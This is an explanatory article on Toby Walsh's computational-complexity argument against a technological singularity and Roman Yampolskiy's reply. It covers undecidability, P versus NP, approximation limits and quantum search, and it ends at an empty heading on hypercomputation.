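# Walsh's Computational-Complexity Argument Against the Singularity, and Yampolskiy's Reply

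## Background: the intelligence explosion and the limits of computation

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six arguments against the prediction that machine intelligence will one day start to grow exponentially. The last rests on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Walsh argues that some problems are so hard that no growth in computing performance will make them practical to solve. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied to all six arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

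### An explosion and a singularity

The disputed idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which Walsh quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Good did not specify how much better each generation would be than the one before, or how long each would take to build.

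Writers have used the word "singularity" more loosely. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years, and Ray Kurzweil later put the singularity at around 2045. Walsh defines the technological singularity more exactly as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

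The function 1/(1 − t) has a true singularity at t = 1, because it grows past every bound as t approaches 1. An exponential function such as 2ᵗ has no singularity, because its value and rate of growth are finite at every t. Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Walsh does not propose a way to measure intelligence and assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

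AI could progress a great deal without a singularity as Walsh defines it. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016 and denied only runaway growth. Good did not specify a growth curve for his intelligence explosion. Machines that improved one another at a slowing pace could still leave people far behind, which would confirm much of what Good foresaw without meeting Walsh's definition.

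### Problems that no algorithm solves

Some limits on computers do not depend on speed. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, however much time it has. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide, given the text of a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program is not enough, because someone who has watched it run for a year cannot tell whether it will stop the next day.

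Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program halts. Suppose a program H could always do so correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H outputs "halts" and halting if H outputs "runs for ever". When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption.

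The proof that the halting problem is undecidable does not depend on how fast a program runs, so faster hardware does not help. But the theorem only rules out a single method that is right about every program. Whether a particular program halts may be obvious, or it may be a hard mathematical problem. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the undecidability of the general problem does not prevent a human or machine from finding out whether it halts.

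### Running time and what speed buys

Theorists measure how long a decidable problem takes to solve by counting an algorithm's elementary steps as a function of n, the size of the input. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. This is a polynomial running time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, an exponential running time in which each additional switch doubles the work. Trying every order in which to visit n cities takes n! steps (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which grows even faster. For 20 cities, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

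A computer that runs a billion steps a second completes 10¹⁸ steps in about 32 years. A machine a million times faster completes 10²⁴ steps in the same time.

| Steps for an input of size n | Largest n within 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n on a machine a million times faster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 times as large |
| 2ⁿ | 59 | 79 | 20 more |
| n! | 19 | 24 | 5 more |

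A faster machine multiplies the reachable problem size for a polynomial algorithm but only adds to it for an exponential one. If the machine is k times faster, the reachable n is multiplied by the cube root of k for an n³ algorithm and increases by log₂ k for a 2ⁿ algorithm. A millionfold speedup is roughly 2²⁰, or twenty doublings. If speed doubled every two years, the pace Walsh cites for the number of transistors on a chip, this speedup would take forty years and raise the limit for the 2ⁿ algorithm from 59 switches to 79. The n! algorithm gains even less because each new city multiplies the work by a larger factor, 25 for the 25th city and 26 for the 26th.

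All of this assumes the algorithm stays the same. A better algorithm for the same problem can move it to a different row of the table, which no faster chip can do. Much of complexity theory is therefore about which problems have a polynomial-time algorithm.

### P, NP and NP-hard problems

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "feasible", though an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time and is still too slow to use. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a quip by the computer scientist Alan Perlis that for every polynomial-time algorithm, there is an exponential one he would rather run.

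NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. In 3-SAT, the example that theorists use most, the input is a list of three-term clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for the n variables makes every clause true. Checking a proposed choice takes one pass through the list, but a brute-force search may have to try all 2ⁿ choices.

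3-SAT is important because other problems translate into it. One example is the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The formula for this problem has three variables for each country, one for each colour. For every country, a clause requires it to have at least one colour, and for every pair of neighbours, further clauses forbid them from sharing one. The formula has a solution exactly when the map has a colouring, so a fast method for 3-SAT would also be a fast method for colouring maps. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability in polynomial time. A problem with this property is called NP-hard. It is at least as hard as every problem in NP, because a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for each of them.

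The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is also NP-hard. So is finding a large clique, a group whose members all know one another. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow imagines searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Fortnow notes that nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. He counts tens of thousands of such problems, all equivalent, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do.

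Nobody has proved whether P equals NP, so NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if they differ. Most computer scientists believe they do, but the question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Circuits that only add and multiply can compute the determinant of an n-by-n matrix with polynomially many operations. The two proofs show that they cannot do this for the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs. These results come close to P ≠ NP but do not settle it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), circuits limited to arithmetic may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and the new methods do not handle its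 full power.

A month earlier, by contrast, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture, accepted by many theorists, that 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. The running time is still not polynomial, so P and NP may yet differ. The discovery also does not change what anyone can compute in practice. According to a calculation in Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a similar algorithm from OpenAI remains an exhaustive search until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

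Specialists disagree about how long the P versus NP question will stay open. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it after the VP ≠ VNP result. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Both expect that P ≠ NP. Even a proof that P = NP might make little practical difference because, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity, the algorithm could be too slow ever to use.

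### Hard inputs and ordinary ones

Most theorems about running time concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. This can be much slower than the typical case, as the sorting method Quicksort shows. Quicksort picks one item, divides the rest into smaller and larger, and repeats this on each part. In the worst case, every division is lopsided and sorting n items takes about n² steps, whereas another method, merge sort, never takes more than about n log n. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that Quicksort is still usually the faster of the two.

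The gap can be enormous for NP-hard problems. According to the table, exhaustive search on 3-SAT reaches its limit at 59 variables. Yet engineers translate planning problems into formulas with millions of variables and clauses, and programs called SAT solvers handle them. These programs exploit the formulas' structure. Setting one variable often forces the values of many others, and after a dead end the solver records a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake. In the travelling salesman problem, trying every order fails at 20 cities, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. These results don't contradict NP-hardness, because a solver that copes with a million formulas from industry may still fail on a formula of a few hundred variables built to be difficult.

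When finding an exact answer would take too much computation, programmers use heuristics, methods that often work well in practice but aren't guaranteed to do so for every input. A simple heuristic for the travelling salesman problem starts with any round trip, finds two legs that cross on the map, reconnects their four cities to remove the crossing, and repeats until no crossings remain. The resulting tour may be excellent or mediocre. By 2007, more refined methods had produced a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

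That percentage describes one tour of one set of places, whereas an approximation ratio is the fraction of the best possible value that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach on every input. Suppose that each clause of a 3-SAT formula involves three different variables, and that the aim is now to make as many clauses true as possible. If each variable is set by a coin toss, a clause fails only when all three of its terms are false. This happens one time in eight, so on average seven eighths of the clauses are true. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee at least that many by fixing the variables one at a time, each time choosing a value that doesn't lower the expected number of true clauses. Since the best possible setting can at most make every clause true, the algorithm has an approximation ratio of at least 7/8.

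For tours, where shorter is better, theorists state the guarantee as a multiple of the optimal length. One simple method guarantees a tour at most twice the optimum, provided that a direct leg is never longer than a detour. It finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, then follows every road once in each direction, skipping cities already visited. Removing one leg from the best round trip leaves a network that connects all the cities, so the shortest network cannot be longer than the best trip. Following each road twice therefore gives at most double the optimal length, and skipping cities never lengthens the route. The guarantee holds for every map that satisfies the assumption, including maps on which a cleverer heuristic would do badly. Theorists can also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee better than a given ratio, though these proofs, like NP-hardness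 results, usually depend on the assumption that P does not equal NP.

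## Walsh's argument, 2016 to 2017

Walsh's six arguments are that faster thinking is not the same as greater intelligence, that human intelligence is not a special threshold, that skill at a task differs from the ability to improve that skill, that work on AI brings diminishing returns, that intelligence may have natural limits, and that computational complexity restricts what any computer can do. The complexity argument is one paragraph of about 150 words and cites no theorem. In it, Walsh adds that complexity may be one of the natural limits on intelligence, so the last two arguments overlap.

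Walsh made small changes for the 2017 *AI Magazine* version, such as dropping a remark that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities, but he left the complexity paragraph the same.

### Exponential growth and exponential cost

Walsh claims that exponential growth in performance is not enough to run super-exponential algorithms. Suppose that computing speed doubles every year. An exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps can then handle an input one unit larger each year. Trying all n! orders of n cities is super-exponential, so the gains come more slowly. Going from 19 cities to 20 multiplies the work by 20, which requires log₂ 20, or about 4.3, years of doubling. Going from 99 to 100 requires 6.6 years. A machine that can just manage 19 cities today would need about 468 years of doubling to manage 100. The number of cities it can manage keeps growing as long as the doubling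 continues, but very slowly.

A better algorithm can solve larger problems in the same number of steps. For the travelling salesman problem, a method from 1962 finds the best routes through small groups of cities and extends them one city at a time. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, so it can handle 48 cities in 10¹⁸ steps, while exhaustive search can handle only 19. Walsh's claim therefore applies to every possible machine only when the problem is hard for all algorithms.

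Theorists have proved that some problems are this hard, without assuming that P differs from NP. Deciding which side can force a win in chess on an n-by-n board takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether statements about the addition of whole numbers are true takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ. If computing power doubles at a steady rate, increasing n by one then takes about as many years as all the earlier increases combined.

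For NP-hard problems, the claim needs more than P ≠ NP, which rules out polynomial time but allows running times between polynomial and exponential. For example, an algorithm that takes n to the power log₂ n steps could handle inputs of size 212 within 10¹⁸ steps. A machine a million times faster could handle inputs of size 487 in the same time, while the same speedup would add only about 20 to the largest input size a 2ⁿ algorithm could handle. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, yearly doubling of computing speed can add only a roughly fixed number of variables a year to the largest 3-SAT formula that a machine can be sure of solving. The hypothesis has been neither proved nor refuted.

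The proofs of VP ≠ VNP leave a similar gap. Aaronson explains that Anthropic's proof shows that arithmetic circuits for the permanent must have a size of at least about e^((log n)^(4/3)). That is more than any polynomial but far less than the roughly 2ⁿ operations the best known method uses. The number of operations actually needed could lie anywhere between the two.

### Undecidable problems and traditional computers

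Walsh is right that better performance cannot make an undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, decidable. But people have no general method for solving the halting problem either, so this limit applies to both machines and their designers.

Walsh restricts the argument to "traditional models of computation", meaning Turing machines and any model that can compute the same things in comparable time. The restriction matters for a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. If a computer's speed grew like 1/(1 − t), it would complete infinitely many steps before t = 1. It could then solve the halting problem by running any program and checking whether it had stopped by that time. No physical computer could do this. Walsh notes that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, under which a machine completes finitely many steps in any finite time.

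### How closely heuristics can approximate

Walsh concedes that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. He knew this from his research with Ian Gent in the 1990s on which satisfiability problems are hard in practice. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution, which solvers find quickly, and those with many clauses almost never have one. The hardest formulas cluster in between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable.

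He then argues that heuristics also have "fundamental limits", so a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problems, "even approximately". A heuristic without a guarantee may find the best answer for any particular input, so no theorem limits how well it does on individual inputs. Theorists can prove limits on the approximation ratio of a polynomial-time algorithm, but these limits differ greatly from problem to problem.

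| Problem | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack: pack the most valuable items within a weight limit | Any chosen fraction below 1 of the best value | The best value itself |
| Max-3SAT: make as many three-variable clauses true as possible | 7/8 of the best number | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Max-Cut: split a network in two, separating as many linked pairs as possible | About 0.878 of the best number | Any fixed fraction above that |
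| Vertex Cover: choose the fewest nodes that touch every link | At most twice the smallest number | Any fixed multiple below 2 |
| Clique: find the largest group, among n people, who all know one another | Little better than a single person | A group within a factor of n^0.99 of the largest |

Knapsack is NP-hard, but rounding makes it easy to approximate. An exact method finds the lightest set of items for each possible total value, which is slow only when the values are large numbers. To get within 1 per cent of the optimum, a program can round each value down to a multiple of a unit equal to 1 per cent of the most valuable item's value, divided by the number of items. The total rounding error is then at most 1 per cent of that item's value. If every item fits in the knapsack on its own, the optimum is worth at least as much as that item, so the error is also at most 1 per cent of the optimum.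 For 100 items, this takes around 10⁸ steps, or a tenth of a second at a billion steps a second. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ selections at that speed would take about 40 trillion years.

Max-3SAT has no such shortcut if P differs from NP. The proof starts from the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem of 1992. According to the theorem, the evidence for any yes answer in NP can be written so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably notice if it is false. Johan Håstad sharpened the result until three bits were enough, which gave him a way to translate one formula into another. If the original formula has a solution, some setting of the new formula's variables makes every clause true; if it has none, no setting makes more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses true. An algorithm that guaranteed a larger fraction could tell the two cases apart, and would therefore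 solve 3-SAT.

Håstad's theorem supports Walsh strongly here. Coin tosses make 7/8 of the clauses true on average, and on the hardest formulas no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better result, however intelligent its designer. The limit can depend on the type of computer, as Walsh allows. Remmerswaal (2026) builds on Håstad's theorem and assumes that conventional computers cannot factor whole numbers in polynomial time. Under that assumption, the paper proves that there is an optimisation problem on which a quantum computer can guarantee 0.99 of the optimum but a conventional one cannot guarantee 7/8 + 0.01.

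### Max-Cut and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

When Walsh wrote, the exact limit for Max-Cut depended on an unproved conjecture. Assigning each node to a side by coin toss separates half of the linked pairs on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. Their algorithm represents each node by an arrow of length 1 in a high-dimensional space, and chooses the arrows so that those of linked nodes point as far apart as possible. Each linked pair scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its arrows, and the highest possible total score is at least the size of the best cut. A computer can find, in polynomial time, arrows whose total score is as close to this maximum as desired. The algorithm then divides the space with a random plane through the origin, and the nodes on each side form one group.

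The plane separates a pair with probability θ/π. The ratio of this probability to the pair's score reaches its minimum, 0.878, at an angle of about 134 degrees, so on average the cut contains at least 0.878 of the best possible number of pairs. Before 2026, theorists had proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, was NP-hard. They did not know whether a better algorithm could guarantee, for example, 0.9.

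Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 implied that none could unless P equals NP. In a unique game, every node of a network must receive one of k labels, and each link carries a rule by which the label at one end determines the label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every rule, a program can easily find it by picking a label for one node, following the links, and trying the next label if it meets a contradiction. This method fails once even a few rules have to be broken, because a single bad link can make all the labels after it wrong. Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from networks in which at most 1 per cent can, and likewise for percentages still closer to 100 and 0. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the problem can be extremely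 hard "even if you’re willing to settle for a poor approximation".

An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and the company published the proof on 6 October 2026 along with hundreds of other results. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The *Unique Games* paper translates 3-SAT into unique games in polynomial time, which makes the games NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper almost unreadable without an AI's help. Its central construction is a new way of encoding labels, which Moshkovitz found completely unlike the codes that specialists had been using.

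The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also proves directly, without relying on this proof, that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Another direct proof shows that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two for Vertex Cover is NP-hard. Walsh's claim about approximation is therefore better supported than in 2016. A machine could now beat these limits in polynomial time only if P equals NP, whereas before October 2026 the limits might also have failed because the Unique Games Conjecture was false.

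The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular grid in n dimensions that lies nearest to a given target. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that even coming within a factor that grows as a power of n is hard. Yuen (2026) pointed out in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that this result needs no conjecture like Unique Games.

All these limits concern worst cases. The Goemans–Williamson guarantee falls to 0.878 only if nearly all the linked arrows meet at about 134 degrees. When linked arrows point in opposite directions, the random plane always separates them, so nothing is lost. A guaranteed 88 per cent of the best cut may also count as solving the problem "well" for many purposes, so Clique and the closest vector problem are better examples for Walsh than Max-Cut.

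### The missing step

Even if P differs from NP and some problems cannot be solved efficiently in the worst case, exactly or approximately, it does not follow that machine intelligence cannot grow exponentially. That conclusion also requires that a machine must solve such problems to improve itself, or that the uses of intelligence depend on solving them, and Walsh argues for neither premise.

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that self-improvement requires solving hard problems exactly in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training a neural network is NP-complete in the worst case, even if the network has only three nodes. Yet the advances from deep learning, which Walsh calls impressive, came from training far larger networks. Engineers usually adjust a network's connections in small steps that reduce its errors, and they accept a good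 result without knowing whether it is the best. Finding mathematical proofs is also hard in theory. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, and deciding whether it has a proof of any length is undecidable, yet OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Future steps in self-improvement may be harder than any of these, but worst-case theorems alone can't establish that.

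Walsh's conclusion does not follow directly from undecidability. A machine that redesigns itself must judge whether a proposed successor is better. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no machine can have a method that correctly evaluates every possible successor. But it doesn't need such a method, just as human engineers don't need one to improve their programs. It needs only to find one better design that it can recognise as better, and it can limit its search to designs it can test.

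Walsh comes closest to the missing premise in his argument from diminishing returns. He suggests that even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to become more intelligent may get harder even faster. This would connect difficulty to growth, but Walsh presents it only as a possibility. He supports it with Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake", the idea that understanding natural systems more deeply requires ever more specialised knowledge. Allen and Greaves use "complexity" in the everyday sense, which is unrelated to running times.

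Growth can still be exponential when the difficulty of improvement rises steeply. If the first redesign requires 2 steps, the next 4, and the k-th 2ᵏ, and each one doubles the machine's speed, every redesign takes the same amount of time and speed grows exponentially. If the k-th requires k! steps instead, each redesign from the third onwards takes longer than the one before, and growth falls below exponential. Growth therefore depends on how the work required for an improvement compares with the gain from it. Later writers have tried to model this relationship, which no theorem about 3-SAT or Max-Cut determines.

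The other possible premise is that a machine's intelligence is measured by the largest problem it can solve, such as the number of switches it can set correctly by searching their combinations. If computing power doubles every year and the algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, that measure would rise by one a year, which is not exponential growth. But the same progress is exponential if intelligence is measured by the number of combinations the machine can search. Since Walsh does not choose between such scales, the complexity argument cannot settle whether the machine's intelligence grows exponentially.

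The abstract of the 2017 version describes the singularity as "runaway technological growth", which shifts attention from the machine's intelligence to what it produces. Hard problems could slow this growth if valuable technologies depended on solving their worst cases. Some problems also leave little room for improvement. Heuristics have already brought the world tour of 1.9 million places to within about one part in 2,000 of the shortest possible length, so greater intelligence could not shorten it by more than that, even if P equalled NP.

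None of this conflicts with Walsh's forecast of superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056. Complexity limits also apply to people, but complexity theory does not establish how far human intelligence is from those limits, and Walsh sees no reason to think it is either close or far. Walsh concludes that people might have to program much of a superhuman AI "painfully ourselves", and that the effect on society might then be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists expect. The complexity argument does not support this conclusion, because a problem that is intractable for the machine is just as intractable for its programmers.

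## Yampolskiy's reply, 2015 to 2018

Yampolskiy had published much the same objection a year before Walsh. His *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys software that becomes better at improving itself and collects arguments that this process must run into limits. He writes that some problems are unsolvable at any level of intelligence and that, if P differs from NP, others will "always remain only approximately solvable". He says better solutions to these will come from additional hardware, "not higher intelligence". Walsh's 2016 paper does not cite this work.

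Yampolskiy supports the assumption that P differs from NP by citing his own 2011 paper, *Construction of an NP Problem with an Exponential Lower Bound*. A correct construction of that kind would prove that P ≠ NP, but the question is still open.

### Hardware and better algorithms

Even if P differs from NP, that does not imply that only better hardware can improve solutions, because it does not settle how far an exponential-time algorithm can improve on exhaustive search or how close to the optimum a polynomial-time algorithm can get.

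Uwe Schöning's 1999 algorithm for 3-SAT shows how much a better algorithm can help. It starts from a random setting of the n variables, picks a false clause, and flips one of its three variables at random. Any solution must differ from the current setting on at least one of the three, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to it. After 3n flips without success, the algorithm restarts from a new random setting. If the formula has a solution, about (4/3)ⁿ restarts will probably find one. In 10¹⁸ steps the algorithm can handle roughly 120 variables, while exhaustive search can handle 59. Exhaustive search would need a machine about 10¹⁸ times faster to reach 120 in the same time.

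Hardware helps least with these problems. Yampolskiy's claim is closest to true where software has already reached a proven limit. In Max-3SAT, for example, no polynomial-time method can guarantee satisfying more than 7/8 of the maximum number of satisfiable clauses unless P equals NP, but a faster machine can still solve slightly larger formulas exactly.

The claim also conflicts with the paper's introduction, where Yampolskiy counts "finding closer approximations to optimal solutions" as a way for software to improve. He later adds that a system needs new algorithms, not just faster hardware, to get better at improving itself.

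### Is self-improvement NP-complete?

Yampolskiy also suggests that creating self-improving software is probably NP-complete, because even simple metareasoning problems are. Metareasoning means deciding which reasoning to spend time on. In 2003, Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three such problems are hard.

One problem Conitzer and Sandholm study is how to divide computing time among several tasks. In their example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities, using a program that finds better routes the longer it runs. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, for a saving of 2.5. With six hours, it is better to spend all six on the third city, for a saving of 4. Some tasks yield savings only after a long run, so choosing among them resembles choosing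 items for a knapsack. They use this resemblance to prove that the problem is NP-complete.

This kind of hardness is mild. If each extra minute on a task gained less than the one before, the company could solve the problem in polynomial time by giving each minute to the city where it gained most. Even without that condition, the rounding method for the knapsack problem finds a division of time within 1 per cent of the best.

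In another of Conitzer and Sandholm's problems, a prospecting robot must decide which sites to test for metal before it digs. This is NP-hard even if each site needs only one test. Their hardest problem is to choose tests that identify an unknown situation. For example, a robot at the edge of a gap must find out whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and each result affects which test it should run next. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Those problems include all the problems in NP and probably harder ones.

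None of this shows that self-improvement is NP-complete. A general problem is at least as hard as its special cases, so if a self-improving machine had to solve these problems optimally, its task would be NP-hard. To be NP-complete, the task would also have to be a yes-or-no question whose yes answers a computer can check quickly, and Rice's theorem rules out a general check of whether a redesigned program is more intelligent. A machine also does not need to divide its time optimally. Conitzer and Sandholm recommend looking for metareasoning methods that are usually fast or approximately optimal, and they did not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning.

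The difficulty also depends on how theorists define the problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that one version, for an agent whose actions have uncertain results, is solvable in polynomial time. The paper still calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", because the agent must also decide how long to spend on metareasoning, how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

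### Constant factors and distant limits

Two other remarks in the 2015 paper could have served as answers to Walsh. In one, Yampolskiy points out that complexity notation can omit large constant factors, which may determine which of two algorithms is faster in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes 1,000n² steps is slower than one that takes n³ until n reaches 1,000.

Yampolskiy also concludes that present systems are probably very far from the upper limits on computation. Self-improvement that eventually levelled off could therefore still look to people like the creation of superintelligence.

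How much room remains depends on the problem. The physicist Seth Lloyd, whom Yampolskiy cites, calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In 32 years, a machine that runs a billion steps a second could complete an n³ algorithm for inputs of size up to a million, while Lloyd's computer could handle inputs of size up to about 8 × 10¹⁹. For an exhaustive search through the settings of n switches, Lloyd's computer would raise the limit only from 59 switches to 198.

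### What the reply says about complexity

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) compared his earlier arguments with Walsh's, called the two sets almost identical, and answered both. The journal *Information* published the final version, Yampolskiy (2018), as a commentary in July 2018.

Section 3.6, on computational complexity, is three sentences long. Yampolskiy agrees that undecidable problems remain undecidable but denies that this limits an intelligence explosion, because a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent. He adds that plenty of solvable problems exist "at all levels of difficulty". He also writes that Walsh "correctly points out" that most limits from complexity are only problems with current models of computation, and that switching to other models avoids them. His examples are quantum computing and some forms of hypercomputation, "perhaps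 not yet discovered". Hypercomputation is hypothetical computation that could solve problems no Turing machine can. The section does not argue from constant factors or approximation, although Yampolskiy had mentioned both in 2015.

Yampolskiy is right that superintelligence does not require solving undecidable problems. He defines a superintelligent system as one superior to people in all domains, and people have no general method for solving these problems either. But Walsh already expected superhuman machines and denied only that their intelligence would grow exponentially.

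The point about undecidability also does not address Walsh's claim that even a superhuman machine will be unable to solve some classes of problems approximately. Those problems can be decidable and still take far too long. Yampolskiy did not extend his answer to them, though he could have, since superintelligence does not require a good worst-case guarantee for Clique either.

The remark about solvable problems is also true. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For example, some problems are solvable in about n³ steps but not in n². The proof resembles Turing's. A program simulates any given program for a limited number of steps and then outputs the opposite answer, so no program that finishes within the limit can match it.

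There is therefore no hardest solvable problem. Even after a machine has learned to play draughts perfectly, a better machine could still outperform it on other problems. But "solvable" here includes problems that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Walsh argues that faster computers make slow progress on such problems, and the existence of harder ones does not change that.

Walsh also did not concede what Yampolskiy says he did. Walsh limited his argument to traditional models of computation, but that does not imply that anyone can build other kinds of machines, or that such machines would escape most of the limits.

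### Quantum search

Quantum computers can factor whole numbers in polynomial time, using a method Peter Shor found in 1994, and most theorists believe conventional computers cannot. If they cannot, Remmerswaal's 2026 result shows that a quantum computer can also guarantee a better approximation than a conventional one for at least one optimisation problem. But factoring is probably not NP-hard, and no known quantum algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

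Lov Grover published a general quantum search method in 1996. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is correct, and that a computer can check any candidate but there is no other information about which is correct. A conventional computer may have to check nearly all of them. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the candidates, in which each has a number called an amplitude. A measurement yields one candidate, and the probability of each is the square of its amplitude. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each step of Grover's method reverses the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average.

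With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude makes it −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Reflecting each amplitude about 1/4 then turns −1/2 into 1 and the others into 0, so a measurement is certain to give the correct candidate. When the number of candidates, N, is large, each step at first adds only about 2/√N to the correct amplitude, and the method needs about 0.79 × √N steps.

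For n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so Grover's method takes about 2^(n/2) steps. Within 10¹⁸ steps, this raises the largest number of switches that can be handled from 59 to 119. A machine a million times faster can handle 159. Each doubling of speed adds two switches instead of one, so exponential growth in speed still brings only linear growth in the size of the problem. In 10¹⁸ steps, a quantum search through every order can solve the travelling salesman problem for 32 cities, compared with 19 for a conventional search and 48 for the 1962 algorithm on a conventional computer.

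No quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's when there are no other clues. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved in a 1997 paper that any such method needs at least a number of checks proportional to √N. Suppose an algorithm makes T checks when no candidate is correct. At each check, the squares of the amplitudes add up to at most 1 across the N candidates, so some candidate's total over all T checks is at most T/N. If that candidate were correct, the computer's final state would differ by at most about 2T/√N. When T is much smaller than √N, the two final states are almost the same, so no measurement can reliably distinguish them.

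The theorem does not cover methods that exploit the structure of a problem such as 3-SAT, as conventional SAT solvers do. Nobody has proved that a quantum computer cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time this way, and such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Spiropulu and Neven (2026) argue that AI with access to quantum hardware will have capabilities that AI on conventional hardware cannot match. That could be true of tasks such as simulating molecules even if NP-hard problems remain intractable.

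### Hypercomputation

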